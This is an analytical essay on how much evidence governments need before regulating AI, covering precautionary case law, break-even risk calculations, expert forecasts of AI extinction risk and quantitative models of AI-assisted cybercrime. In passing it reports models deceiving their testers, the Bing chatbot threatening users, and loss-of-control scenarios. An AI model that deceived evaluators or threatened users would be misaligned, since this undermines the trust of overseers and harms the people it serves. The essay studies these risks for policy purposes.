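The Commission is cautious about shifting the burden of proof to producers. European consumers usually have to show that a product is dangerous, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. Medicines, pesticides and food additives are exceptions. A precautionary measure may require a producer to prove that its product is safe, but only case by case. A general rule that AI companies must prove their models safe would therefore go beyond the principle as the Commission understands it, and legislators would have to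 adopt it as a licensing law.

### Antibiotics in animal feed

A case about animal feed helped clarify the minimum evidence a government needs before it acts. Farmers used to add small doses of antibiotics to feed to make animals grow faster. In December 1998 the EU withdrew its approval of four of these antibiotics, including virginiamycin, which only Pfizer made. Officials feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to virginiamycin and pass that resistance to bacteria in people. A related family of human medicines, the streptogramins, might then stop working.

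The evidence was incomplete. Denmark had banned the antibiotic virginiamycin after a report from its veterinary laboratory, but the laboratory acknowledged that there was no acute threat, since Danish doctors did not yet use streptogramins. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition saw no immediate risk to public health in Denmark and thought a full risk assessment would have to wait for figures on how much resistance passes from livestock to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats with new evidence that resistance could spread, but the committee replied that it contained nothing new. The EU banned virginiamycin anyway, and Pfizer sued.

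The EU's Court of First Instance rejected all of Pfizer's claims in September 2002, according to the case record kept by UNEP, the United Nations' environment programme. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) quotes the main passages of the ruling. The judges did not require "conclusive scientific evidence" that the risk was real, but they would not let officials rely on "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" or on "mere conjecture". Officials first had to obtain as thorough a scientific assessment as the circumstances allowed, from independent experts who worked in the open. They could reject the experts' advice only with reasons of the same scientific standard. The court found that the EU had done enough. It called antibiotic resistance a "virtually irreversible phenomenon" and pointed out that precaution would be useless if officials had to wait for the harm to occur.

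The judges also said that scientists did not have the last word because the Commission answers to the European Parliament, while members of a scientific committee answer to no voters. "Scientific legitimacy is not a sufficient basis for the exercise of public authority," the court wrote. The same objection would apply to letting an expert estimate of AI risk settle what governments may do, even if the estimate were good.

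The court's test seems to fit some AI risks better than others. When developers test whether a chatbot helps novices make a pathogen, they produce partial evidence about a mechanism, much as the Danish experimenters did with their rats. The test is harder to apply to loss of control. Researchers have seen models deceive their testers, but deceiving a tester is far from causing a catastrophe, and a court might well want officials to explain how one could lead to the other.

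### Does trade law require a number?

Countries sometimes use health rules to keep out foreign goods, so judges at the World Trade Organization (WTO) have had to decide what evidence a genuine health rule needs. In a dispute over the EU's ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones, a WTO panel initially held that a risk assessment had to be quantitative and had to show a minimum degree of risk. The European Commission reports that the WTO's Appellate Body rejected both requirements.

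The EU still lost the hormone case. Its studies suggested the hormones could cause cancer in general, but had not examined the residues people would eat in meat from treated cattle.

The 2001 asbestos ruling is clearer still about numbers. Canada, a major asbestos exporter, challenged France's ban, arguing that France had to quantify the risk from products such as asbestos cement and that rules on safe handling would have been enough. The Appellate Body let the ban stand. It held that a country does not have to quantify a risk to human health and may evaluate it qualitatively. A country may also choose its own level of protection and rely in good faith on a respected minority of scientists.

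So a health rule can have legal authority without a risk number in trade law, as it can in much of American law. But decades of deaths had shown that asbestos was a hazard, and France lacked only the number. AI regulators often lack both the number and clear evidence of a hazard. The hormone case is a more useful warning for them, because the EU lost it for lack of evidence about the particular product and how people would consume it. A general argument that very capable machines are dangerous would probably have the same weakness.

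### Catastrophes

The strictest versions of the precautionary principle would forbid an activity until somebody proves it safe. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objected in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that such a rule forbids everything, including itself, since a ban also has risks. For example, a country that stops building reactors may burn more coal. Sunstein proposed a narrower principle for potential catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. Officials should compare the worst outcome of each option and lean towards the option whose worst outcome is least bad, after considering what they would give up by choosing it.

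Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, similarly recommends "maximin" for AI, which means choosing the option with the best worst-case outcome. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion and a rule costing $2 billion would prevent it. The worst case is a loss of $1 trillion without the rule and $2 billion with it, so a government that follows maximin adopts the rule without needing to know how likely the catastrophe is.

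One problem with maximin is that it would also justify a rule costing $900 billion. Another is that real rules reduce a risk without removing it. If the catastrophe could still happen, the worst case with the rule is a loss of $1 trillion plus the $2 billion already spent, which is worse than the worst case without it, so maximin, strictly applied, would reject the rule. Tokson avoids both results by limiting the method to risks that are more than trivial and by counting a reduction in risk as a benefit. These amendments are sensible, but an official needs at least a rough idea of the probability to apply them.

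In a still stronger version, governments have a duty to act, not just permission. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that precaution is a general principle of international law and that, together with the human right to life, it obliges states to regulate AI. They rely on the size of the possible harm and on broad agreement that the risk of extinction is not zero. But almost no disaster has a probability of exactly zero, so that part of the argument would oblige governments to guard against nearly everything. The law is also less settled than the argument requires. The European Commission called precaution a full general principle of international law in 2000, but the WTO's judges had declined to decide whether it was one in 1998, and Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still debate its exact content.

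### The dispute over AI

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have imposed safety requirements on the developers of the most powerful AI models. On 24 September, five days before Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, seventeen researchers called for a different approach in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora et al., 2024). They wrote that if governments pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard". They warned that a major law passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good.

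They especially wanted evidence about *marginal risk*, the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already allows. If a search engine gives a would-be poisoner the same recipe as a chatbot, the chatbot adds little risk. They also asked for more transparency from developers, tests that give early warning, and reports of harm after release. Their most original proposal is a blueprint that pairs possible findings with responses in advance. People who disagree about whether AI will ever make large cyberattacks easy could still agree on what a government should do if that happens.

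Arvind Narayanan, one of the seventeen, had taken a harder line a few weeks earlier. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) start from the premise that a government must justify its use of power. Officials who act on somebody's probability of catastrophe must therefore be able to explain that probability to the public. They also argue that the state in a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", and they think forecasts of human extinction from AI are such beliefs. Their example is a ban on publishing AI models for anyone to download. A government would be asking companies and users who benefit from such models to give them up because of a risk it could not explain to them.

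This is the most serious form of the complaint that AI rules lack legitimacy, because it concerns whether the rules can be justified by reasons and would stand even if they were lawful and popular. Tokson replies that the principle would invalidate a large share of existing law. The history of pollution regulation supports this reply. In the Ethyl case, four of the nine judges rejected the EPA's restriction on lead, and they were reasonable people. Many limits on carcinogens assume that risk follows a straight line from high doses to low ones, which a toxicologist can reasonably doubt.

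The principle also considers only one group of people. A company that releases a dangerous model exposes others to a risk they did not choose, because of its own controversial belief that the model is safe enough. Those people, too, could reasonably reject that belief. If a government declines to act, it is still deciding that they will bear the uncertainty.

But Narayanan and Kapoor say that explanation matters most when a policy imposes a heavy burden that falls unevenly, and that forecasts need less justification when the stakes are lower. Read this way, their position is close to the sliding scale in the Ethyl case, where Judge Wright asked for less evidence as the possible harm grew, except that they ask for more evidence as the restriction grows.

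### What a high bar leaves unstudied

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) raises a different objection to demanding evidence before acting. It accepts that evidence is indispensable, but argues that the evidence a government can see depends on what the law makes companies look for and disclose, so a government that waits for proof may never get any.

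The chatbot that Microsoft added to its Bing search engine in February 2023 sometimes threatened users. Microsoft fixed the problem but, according to Casper and colleagues, never published a report on what had gone wrong. Companies also have a legal reason not to write such things down. Casper and colleagues quote standard advice from lawyers, who warn that an engineer's email about a design flaw can sway a jury against the company. If companies have no duty to investigate and record dangers, they may be safer not knowing about them.

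A good record can mislead as well. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it broke apart on its tenth, and those successes had helped engineers discount the warnings.

Casper and colleagues cite tobacco and fossil fuels as historical examples. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General formally linked cigarettes to lung cancer, a cancer doctor told Congress that it should do nothing about smoking "unless it can be supported by reasonably positive evidence". In 1990 the physicist Fred Singer called the science of global warming too uncertain to justify drastic action, although a 1968 report commissioned by the American oil industry's trade association had already connected rising carbon dioxide with melting ice caps and rising seas.

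These precedents are good evidence that an industry can delay action by calling for more research. They are weaker evidence for acting before the research exists, because in both cases much of it already existed and companies played it down or withheld it. Both alarms also turned out to be right, whereas the alarm over recombinant DNA led to rules that scientists soon found too strict, and asking for more evidence about saccharin in 1977 would have been reasonable.

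Casper and colleagues also report that five of the seventeen researchers had ties to AI businesses that their article did not disclose. The complaint about disclosure is reasonable, but it does not show that the researchers' argument was wrong.

Casper and colleagues base their main proposal on a distinction between two types of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation limits how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. They concede that scientific ignorance can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, since these produce the missing knowledge. They list 15 goals for regulators, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, whistleblower protection and reports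 of serious incidents.

The two papers therefore disagree less than their titles suggest. Bommasani and colleagues wanted a high standard of evidence only for highly committal policy, and were open to a register, testing and incident reports. But they mostly called for studying these measures, whereas Casper and colleagues wanted governments to require them at once.

### The California report

After his veto, Newsom asked three senior scholars to advise the state on how to govern AI. The result, published in June 2025, was *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). It has the same first lead writer as the 2024 call for a high evidentiary standard, and it defines evidence broadly to include observed harm, simulations, tests in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and comparisons with the history of other technologies. The report argues that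 people can predict a nuclear weapon would do great harm without watching one explode.

The nuclear example is of limited help because physicists could predict the power of a bomb from a tested theory of chain reactions, and nobody has a comparable theory of how an AI system escapes control. The report's other evidence is more relevant. Between the draft in March 2025 and the final version in June, Anthropic added safeguards to a new model as a precaution, and the report concluded that evidence of risks from weapons and from loss of control had grown.

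The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* describes an "evidence dilemma", a term from an earlier edition of the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments that act early may adopt useless rules, and governments that wait may act too late. The California report recommends measures that make sense while there is no estimate of the risk, such as publishing safety information, protecting whistleblowers and outside researchers, and collecting reports of harm. It took no position on any particular bill, but three months later California enacted SB 53, which adopted several of these ideas.

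### The break-even probability

Judge Wright's scale and that of Narayanan and Kapoor fit into one calculation. Let p be the probability of a catastrophe over some period and L the loss if it happens. A proposed measure costs C over the same period and removes a share r of the risk. Without the measure, the expected loss is p × L. With it, the expected loss is p × (1 − r) × L, and the cost C comes on top. The measure is worth having if

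p × L > p × (1 − r) × L + C

which simplifies to p × r × L > C. The two sides are equal at the break-even probability:

p* = C / (L × r)

Judge Wright's rule, p ≥ k / s, has the same form, except that he left k unspecified and here it is C / r. American agencies have long used break-even analysis for rules whose benefits they cannot quantify, such as security measures against terrorism. An official needs to know only whether p is likely to be above or below p*, not its exact value.

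Suppose that an AI catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and that two measures would each remove a tenth of the risk. One costs $2 billion and the other $20 million. Experts' estimates of the catastrophe's probability range from 0.1 percent to 10 percent.

| Measure | Break-even probability | Net gain if p is 0.1 percent | Net gain if p is 10 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs $2 billion | 2 percent | Loss of $1.9 billion | $8 billion |
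| Costs $20 million | 0.02 percent | $80 million | $9.98 billion |

The experts' estimates of the risk differ by a factor of 100, and whether the $2 billion measure is worth its cost depends on which estimate the government uses. The $20 million measure is worth its cost on all of them, because even the lowest estimate is five times the break-even level. A government could therefore give each expert a reason to accept the cheaper measure that is consistent with that expert's own beliefs, which is the type of reason Narayanan and Kapoor ask for.

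Their own recommendation is stricter. They want policies that help "even if the risk is negligible", which means that the policies must pay for themselves through other benefits. If a measure also brings ordinary benefits worth B, the formula becomes

p* = (C − B) / (L × r)

A $2 billion programme to secure the software of hospitals and power companies might prevent $2 billion of everyday cybercrime. Its break-even probability would then be zero, so even someone who dismisses the risk of catastrophe could support it. Such policies are the easiest to justify, but they might be far from enough if the risk of catastrophe were 10 percent.

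The size of L can also distort the result. Some people count human extinction as an almost unlimited loss, because it would also prevent all future lives. If L is $1,000 trillion, the break-even probability of the $2 billion measure falls from 2 percent to 0.002 percent, and with a large enough L, any extinction scenario would justify any rule. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal hell makes it rational to believe in God. The EU court's ban on conjecture helps here because officials would first have to show scientific grounds for the danger, however large the loss they imagined.

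### Objections to the calculation

The example assumed that the cheap measure removes as much risk as the costly one, but nobody knows whether it does. If the $20 million measure removes 0.1 percent of the risk instead of 10 percent, its break-even probability rises to 2 percent, and the experts disagree again about whether to adopt it. An expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent should support the measure only if it removes at least 2 percent of that risk.

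Beliefs about p and r may also be connected. Someone may put the risk at 10 percent because they think nobody knows how to control very capable AI, and for the same reason expect safety paperwork to achieve almost nothing. If they think the paperwork removes one ten-thousandth of the risk, they value it at $10 million and should reject it if it costs $20 million. An optimist may oppose the same rule because they think there is little risk to remove.

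Process rules partly address this, because much of their value comes from how a government uses the information they produce. Suppose a government thinks 0.1 percent and 10 percent are equally likely. If it has to decide now, it should adopt the $2 billion measure, with an expected net gain of $3.05 billion. If company reports first revealed the true figure, it would adopt the measure only in the dangerous case, and its expected gain would be half of $8 billion, or $4 billion. The information is worth the difference, $950 million. A reporting rule that costs $20 million is therefore worth its cost if it has slightly more than a 2 percent chance of revealing the true figure in time, even if the reports themselves prevent no harm. In this example, all of the gain from the information comes from sparing companies an expensive measure that turns out to be unnecessary.

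Regulation can also create risk, in which case r may be negative. Narayanan and Kapoor think that restricting AI development is likely to make an existential catastrophe more probable. A strict rule might drive developers to a country with weaker safeguards. A measure that adds to the risk has no break-even probability, and it does more harm the more dangerous AI is. But if forecasters cannot know the probability of a catastrophe, it is hard to see how anyone can be confident that restrictions raise it. The objection is much weaker against reporting rules, though a careless report could teach attackers something. Casper and colleagues would publish an edited version and give the full one only to the authorities.

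The formula compares acting now with never acting, but a government can also wait a year and learn more. Waiting is sensible if the harm would arrive slowly and a later rule would still work, but dangerous if the chance to act will pass. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues give the internet as an example. Its designers built it for a small community of users who trusted each other. In 1988 a graduate student's program, which was only supposed to count the connected machines, spread to between 5 and 10 percent of them within a day. Researchers had been warning about such security weaknesses for years, but by the time the internet became a commercial network, the weaknesses were part of its structure. AI development also has at least one step that is hard to undo, since a developer that has let the public download a model cannot get the copies back.

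Rules can be hard to reverse too. The EU called its 1998 ban on the four antibiotics an interim measure that it might reconsider. It never lifted the ban, and in 2006 it also banned the remaining antibiotics that farmers used to promote growth. The EU may well have been right about antibiotics, but companies have some reason to doubt that a "provisional" rule will be temporary.

This raises the fear that cheap rules lead to expensive ones. Casper and colleagues answer that a reporting rule cannot produce a stricter rule by itself, because officials would have to read the reports and be persuaded. They add that a democratic society should not be protected from information about what it consumes. This is a good answer if officials wait for the evidence. But suppose there is a 30 percent chance that the $20 million rule will lead to the $2 billion one whatever the reports contain. The expected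 cost of the package is then $620 million, and if the second rule removes another tenth of the risk, the package removes about 13 percent on average. Its break-even probability is roughly 0.5 percent, so the expert who puts the risk at 0.1 percent now has a sound reason to oppose the $20 million rule, even though it seemed well worth its cost on its own.

Legislators could reassure that expert by separating the two steps. The blueprint that Bommasani, Arora and colleagues proposed would help, because a law could state in advance which findings would justify the expensive rule and require a new vote before that rule took effect. Sceptics would then risk only the $20 million unless those findings emerged. They would still have to trust future legislators to honour this arrangement. They would also want to examine the listed findings closely, since a vague or badly chosen test could trigger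 the $2 billion rule by mistake.

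## Can the risk of an AI catastrophe be put into numbers?

A break-even calculation shows how likely a catastrophe must be before a rule is worth its cost. Someone still has to judge whether the real probability is above or below that level. To estimate it, some researchers ask well-informed people directly, and others describe how the harm would come about and estimate the probability of each step.

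### Asking people for a probability

The Forecasting Research Institute held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. The participants included AI experts and superforecasters, who are people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. Over several months they made forecasts and tried to change one another's minds, with money on offer for persuading others. Nobody could wait until 2100 to see who was right, so the organisers also rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. These were their estimates of the chance that AI will cause human extinction by 2100:

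| Group | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.25 percent | 3 percent | 12 percent |
| Superforecasters | Close to zero | 0.38 percent | 1 percent |

The experts' median is about eight times the superforecasters'. A rule with a break-even probability of 2 percent over the same period would be worth its cost on the experts' median but not on the superforecasters'. Months of argument did little to close the gap, and the organisers reported that few people changed their minds.

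In 2024 the institute published a follow-up in which people worried about AI debated sceptics. Lohn (2026) reports in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25 percent and the sceptics at 0.1 percent. The worried participants pointed out that more intelligent species had wiped out less intelligent ones, and they gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments. The sceptics expected sweeping changes to come slowly and doubted that such arguments were much use.

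The same people might well give different forecasts today, because the tournament ended before the release of ChatGPT and both exercises came before AI models could carry out long tasks on their own.

### No past cases and no theory

Narayanan and Kapoor do not think a government should act on a probability that it cannot explain to the public. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that nobody can explain forecasts of AI existential risk in this way.

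Forecasters usually start by counting similar cases. An insurer prices a driver's policy from the accidents of comparable drivers, and choosing a different comparison group might change the estimate by a fifth. The choice matters more for a political event. In 2015, a forecaster estimating the chance that Greece would leave the euro could have counted failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent machine or lose control of it.

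A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No one has recorded an asteroid impact that destroyed a civilisation, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how their frequency falls with size. They can extend that pattern to large asteroids and use physics to estimate the damage. AI has no equivalent theory, because the outcome depends on future inventions and on how governments and companies respond. The tournament's participants did not use quantitative models for the question. They discussed possibilities such as that an AI might cool the planet to make computers run faster and kill everyone by accident.

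We might still trust a forecaster who has been right before. Narayanan and Kapoor answer this with two imaginary forecasters. F knows the true probability of every event and reports it. G knows it too but never reports less than 1 percent, even for an event with a chance of one in a million. A common measure of skill, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, G's average score is worse than F's by only

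0.01³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003

When F and G forecast different events, this difference is so small compared with the effect of luck that it would take about a trillion forecasts to show that F is better.

The figure of a trillion overstates the difficulty. In a fair contest, both forecasters would forecast the same events, so luck would affect them almost equally and about 80,000 forecasts would be enough. About 800 of those would concern events with a chance below 1 percent. G would expect eight of these events to happen, and about four would. But few if any forecasters have a record like this, and it would consist of elections, wars and prices, so it would not show whether someone who judges the chances of such events well also judges the chance of extinction well.

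Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the forecasts are too high. People who think AI could change the world are more likely to study it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. Some scoring rules give an unlimited penalty to a forecaster who gives zero probability to an event that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to guess high. These biases are plausible, but Narayanan and Kapoor do not measure them. They also leave out reasons why forecasts might be too low, because they think people who want restrictions should have to justify their numbers.

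### What forecasts are good for

Defenders of forecasting reply that everyone in the debate is already making forecasts. Someone who calls the risk "negligible", or who expects restrictions to increase it, has an unstated probability in mind. Words are also a poor way to communicate probabilities. When a researcher asked 23 NATO officers what phrases such as "probably" and "little chance" meant to them, their answers varied widely.

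Forecasters can also revise a number publicly as evidence arrives. In mid-December 2021, users of the forecasting site Metaculus put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. Their forecast reached 70 percent on February 11, 2022, about two weeks before the invasion, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade.

The Ukraine forecasts are a good argument for putting numbers on political events, even unusual ones. They give less reason to trust a forecast about 2100, because the forecasters could follow troop movements daily and learned within three months whether they were right. Forecasting warning signs, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack that cuts off a country's electricity for a day, would be a closer parallel. Someone who puts the risk of extinction at 10 percent and someone who puts it at one in a million could each estimate in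 advance how likely such an attack is and how much it would change their minds.

The two sides hold similar views on this point. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a track record on them. They warn that a precise question can fail to measure what it is meant to. Metaculus users gave a 96 percent chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040, but the question defined parity by performance in graduate exams.

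### Belief, plausibility and ignorance

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks part of the trouble is the demand for a single number. He asks us to imagine that we have seen only three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and then asks what the chances are of rolling a star.

We know that one of the die's six sides has a star, so the evidence for a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls *belief*. Two sides are blank, so at most four could have stars, and the *plausibility* of a star is 4/6. If we assume that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones, the *probability* is 1/3. The gap between belief and plausibility is the share of the die that we have not seen.

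For a catastrophe, let C be the strength of the evidence that it will happen, N the strength of the evidence that it will not, and I our ignorance. The three add up to one. Belief is C and plausibility is 1 − N. Lohn calculates probability from the evidence alone:

p = C / (C + N)

Two very different states of knowledge can therefore produce the same probability.

| Case | For (C) | Against (N) | Ignorance (I) | Plausibility | Probability |
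|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The die | 1/6 | 2/6 | 3/6 | 4/6 | 1/3 |
| A well-understood danger | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| A barely studied danger | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 0.997 | 0.25 |

An official who hears "25 percent" should react differently to the two dangers. More research on the well-understood one would achieve little, so the official has to decide whether a one-in-four chance is acceptable. There is almost no evidence for or against the barely studied one, so research could change the figure completely. The EU court that upheld the ban on virginiamycin would probably distinguish between them too. It refused to let officials act on a purely hypothetical risk, and a danger with a belief of 0.001 comes close to that, however plausible it is.

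Lohn shows that the two groups in the 2024 study could agree on the strength of the evidence for catastrophe and still reach different probabilities. Suppose both put that evidence at 0.0005. The sceptics reach their 0.1 percent if they also have strong evidence against catastrophe (0.4995), and the worried group reaches 25 percent if it has almost none (0.0015). They would then disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe. Nobody asked the participants to rate the evidence for and against separately, so we do not know whether this was their real disagreement.

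The formula itself assumes that the unknown part divides between catastrophe and no catastrophe in the same proportion as the known part. Splitting the unknown part evenly instead would put the risk from the barely studied danger at 0.001 + 0.498, or about 50 percent. Nothing in the evidence favours either assumption, and when the unknown part is this large, the choice between them determines most of the answer.

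Combining experts' beliefs is harder still. Suppose one expert is 15 percent certain of catastrophe and another is 20 percent certain. If both are ignorant about the rest, and their evidence is independent, the combined belief in catastrophe is 1 − 0.85 × 0.80, or 32 percent. If they instead assign the remaining 85 and 80 percent to no catastrophe, a standard rule gives 4.2 percent. Lohn acknowledges that the available rules can give odd and conflicting results, and that belief and plausibility are still attempts to quantify the unknowable. He advises policymakers who ask for a probability to also ask how strong the evidence is for catastrophe and how strong it is against.

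### Building an estimate from a scenario

Other researchers estimate risk in parts instead of asking about catastrophe as a whole. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) adapt a practice from nuclear and other kinds of engineering, where engineers break an accident into steps and estimate each one. Murray and colleagues have tested the method mainly on cybercrime.

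The analysts begin by choosing scenarios. Each combines a type of attacker, a target and a method of attack, and standard lists of the three produce 560 combinations. The analysts drop the unrealistic ones, such as hobbyists attacking a well-guarded military network, and keep a small set that represents the rest. For each scenario, they then estimate the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of completing each step of an attempt and the damage if it succeeds. When an attacker has alternative routes, the analysts combine their probabilities. If a fraudulent email gets an attacker into a network 30 percent of the time and a software flaw does so 20 percent of the time, an attacker who tries both independently has a 44 percent chance of getting in (1 − 0.7 × 0.8).

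Next they estimate the risk without AI, using crime statistics and past cases. In a small check of this stage, they secretly falsified three of 12 probabilities and asked a cybersecurity expert to review all 12. The expert objected to all three false ones.

The risk model uses test scores to account for AI. The analysts pick a test relevant to a step and select about five of its tasks, ordered by difficulty. For each task, they ask experts how likely a criminal gang would be to complete the step with access to an AI model if that task were the hardest the model could do. The experts answer alone, discuss their answers as a group and then revise them. They give a best guess, a lowest and highest plausible value, and their confidence that the true value lies within that range.

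Finally, a computer draws a value for each input from the experts' ranges, calculates the harm and repeats this many times. If the yearly damage exceeds $1 billion in 900 of 1,000 runs, the analysts can report 90 percent confidence that expected damage is above $1 billion. That confidence summarises what the experts believe about the inputs, not how often such damage has been observed.

Experts may need up to a month of part-time work on a single scenario, and few people know both AI and the relevant crime. Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five cybersecurity experts with different backgrounds. When they used two tests of similar skills, the model's estimates stayed within 3.6 percentage points of each other. This shows that the simulated experts are consistent, but their estimates could still all be wrong.

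### A ransomware attack in figures

In a July 2026 paper, Anterola and colleagues use a simpler version of the method to estimate how much cybercrime a powerful AI model would add if anyone could use it. Their reference model is Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic announced in April 2026. One of their ten types of attack is ransomware against large companies, in which criminals take over a company's network and demand payment. They calculate

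added harm = q × N × P × h

This is the earlier formula for expected harm, with q added for the extra attempts that AI makes possible, as a share of N.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts without AI (N) | 50,000 | Assumption |
| Extra attempts (q) | 10 percent | Assumption |
| Chance of success (P) | 60 percent | Test result |
| Loss from each success (h) | $4 million | Assumption |

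The result is 5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million, or $12 billion a year.

The 60 percent comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. In its test, Mythos Preview completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a company's network in six runs out of ten. Anterola and colleagues set the number of attempts and the losses for all ten types of attack so that the total without AI came to $500 billion. That total is other researchers' estimate of the yearly cost of cybercrime worldwide, based on British and American surveys of victims and on what organisations spend on security. The estimate's 90 percent range runs from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues disclose all this and describe their figures as illustrations.

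The answer changes a great deal with small changes in the method.

| Change | Added harm per year |
|---|---|
| None | $12 billion |
| Use an earlier test, in which the same model succeeded in three runs out of ten | $6 billion |
| Multiply experts' estimates for the separate steps, which gives an 8.4 percent chance of success | $1.7 billion |
| Assume that existing attackers also use the AI and raise their success rate from 50 to 60 percent | $32 billion |

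Anterola and colleagues note the sevenfold gap between 60 and 8.4 percent but do not resolve it. The lower figure is especially hard to reconcile with their assumption that criminals without AI already succeed half the time. The last row of the table follows from their general formula, which compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, while their published estimate counts only the extra attempts.

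The estimated added harm from all ten types of attack is $67.9 billion a year. The paper concludes that public release would add more than $1 billion a year if the true cost of cybercrime is anywhere between $100 billion and $1 trillion. The $1 billion reference point comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to a single incident, not a year's total. But most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing and other common crimes, for which the paper assumes the effect of AI. The conclusion depends very little on the simulated attack, the only measured input, because by the paper's own calculation a model that failed every run would still add $49.9 billion a year.

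They also assume that defenders gain nothing from AI. If AI-assisted defence cancelled all the added phishing, fraud and other common crime, about $18 billion would remain. Perhaps because of these weaknesses, they do not base their proposed safety threshold on the dollar figures. The threshold would apply if a model completed the whole simulated attack even once in a fixed set of trials.

### Biology and automated research

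Anterola and colleagues tried the same calculation for biological weapons and stopped before reaching a number. A model of cybercrime can use records of attacks, losses and software flaws. But sophisticated biological attacks have almost never been attempted in modern times, so nobody has observed how often an attempt is completed, and the number of casualties is hypothetical. Experts can estimate each stage, but there are no records to check their estimates against.

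No accepted test covers the whole sequence from planning through the later stages. AI models do very well on written questions about planning, but the later stages depend more on materials and laboratory skill. Suppose a group has an 80 percent chance of getting through planning and a 1 percent chance of getting through everything after it, for an overall chance of 0.8 percent. Perfect help with planning would raise the overall chance only to 1 percent. Help that raised the chance of completing the later stages to 10 percent would raise the overall chance to 8 percent. Analysts therefore need evidence about the later stages to estimate the risk.

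Anthropic's own trials come closest. In one, participants with an AI model's help scored 1.82 times as high as those without it. A later model raised the ratio to 1.97, close to the ratio of two that the company had named as a warning sign, and the next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and the ratios were published without margins of error, so both the rise and the fall could be due to chance. Anterola and colleagues also warn that the physical barriers may be weakening as AI improves at biological design and laboratory automation, which would soon make an estimate based on today's barriers out of date.

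They faced a different problem with AI that automates AI research. It could speed up every other danger, but it has no single path to harm and no precedent. They therefore proposed a limit on the speed of AI progress instead of one based on expected harm. A company would cross the threshold if its AI models improved at least five times faster than the earlier trend for at least three months. The wording is loose enough to fit the thresholds that three leading companies had already published.

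One measure of progress is an index that combines many tests. On Anthropic's version, the score of its best model rose from 145 to 161 points in the 134 days before Mythos Preview's announcement. An earlier 16-point gain, from Claude 3 Opus to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, took 357 days. Progress was about 2.7 times as fast, well short of five times. Anyone with the scores and dates can repeat the calculation, which is an advantage over the $12 billion figure. But the result does not show whether AI caused the speed-up or the company bought more computers. It also does not show how much harm faster progress would do, so it is not a measure of risk.

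### What nobody can yet check

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop where 22 specialists discussed the unsolved problems of such models. Murray and Lohn are among the co-authors, so the paper is largely an account by specialists of the difficulties in their own field. This makes its frankness more convincing, but the paper is not an outside review.

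Validating the risk models is the hardest of these problems. An insurer can check a flood model against past floods, but AI catastrophes have not happened, and the risk models are meant to help prevent them. The specialists did not agree on what to use instead of outcomes. Analysts can vary each input to see which ones change the result, but a model whose results barely change can still be wrong. They can also test single steps, for example with a randomised trial in which novice hackers attempt a task with or without an AI model. The analysts then compare the difference in results with what their risk model assumed. Such trials will matter more as criminals adopt AI, because records of real attacks will no longer show what attackers achieve without it.

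The inputs to a risk model are also related to one another. An AI model that is good at writing malicious software is probably good at hiding it too, but most risk models treat the two abilities as independent. Suppose an attack has five steps, and analysts think a new AI model is equally likely to be strong, succeeding at each step 90 percent of the time, or weak, succeeding 10 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is 50 percent, and multiplying that average across five steps gives a 3 percent chance of completing the attack. The correct figure is nearly 30 percent, because a strong AI model is strong at every step. Murray and colleagues reduce the problem by asking experts to assess each step on the assumption that the earlier ones succeeded, but they do not claim to have removed it. With ten inputs, there are 45 pairs that might be related, and nobody has the data to estimate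 all of those relationships.

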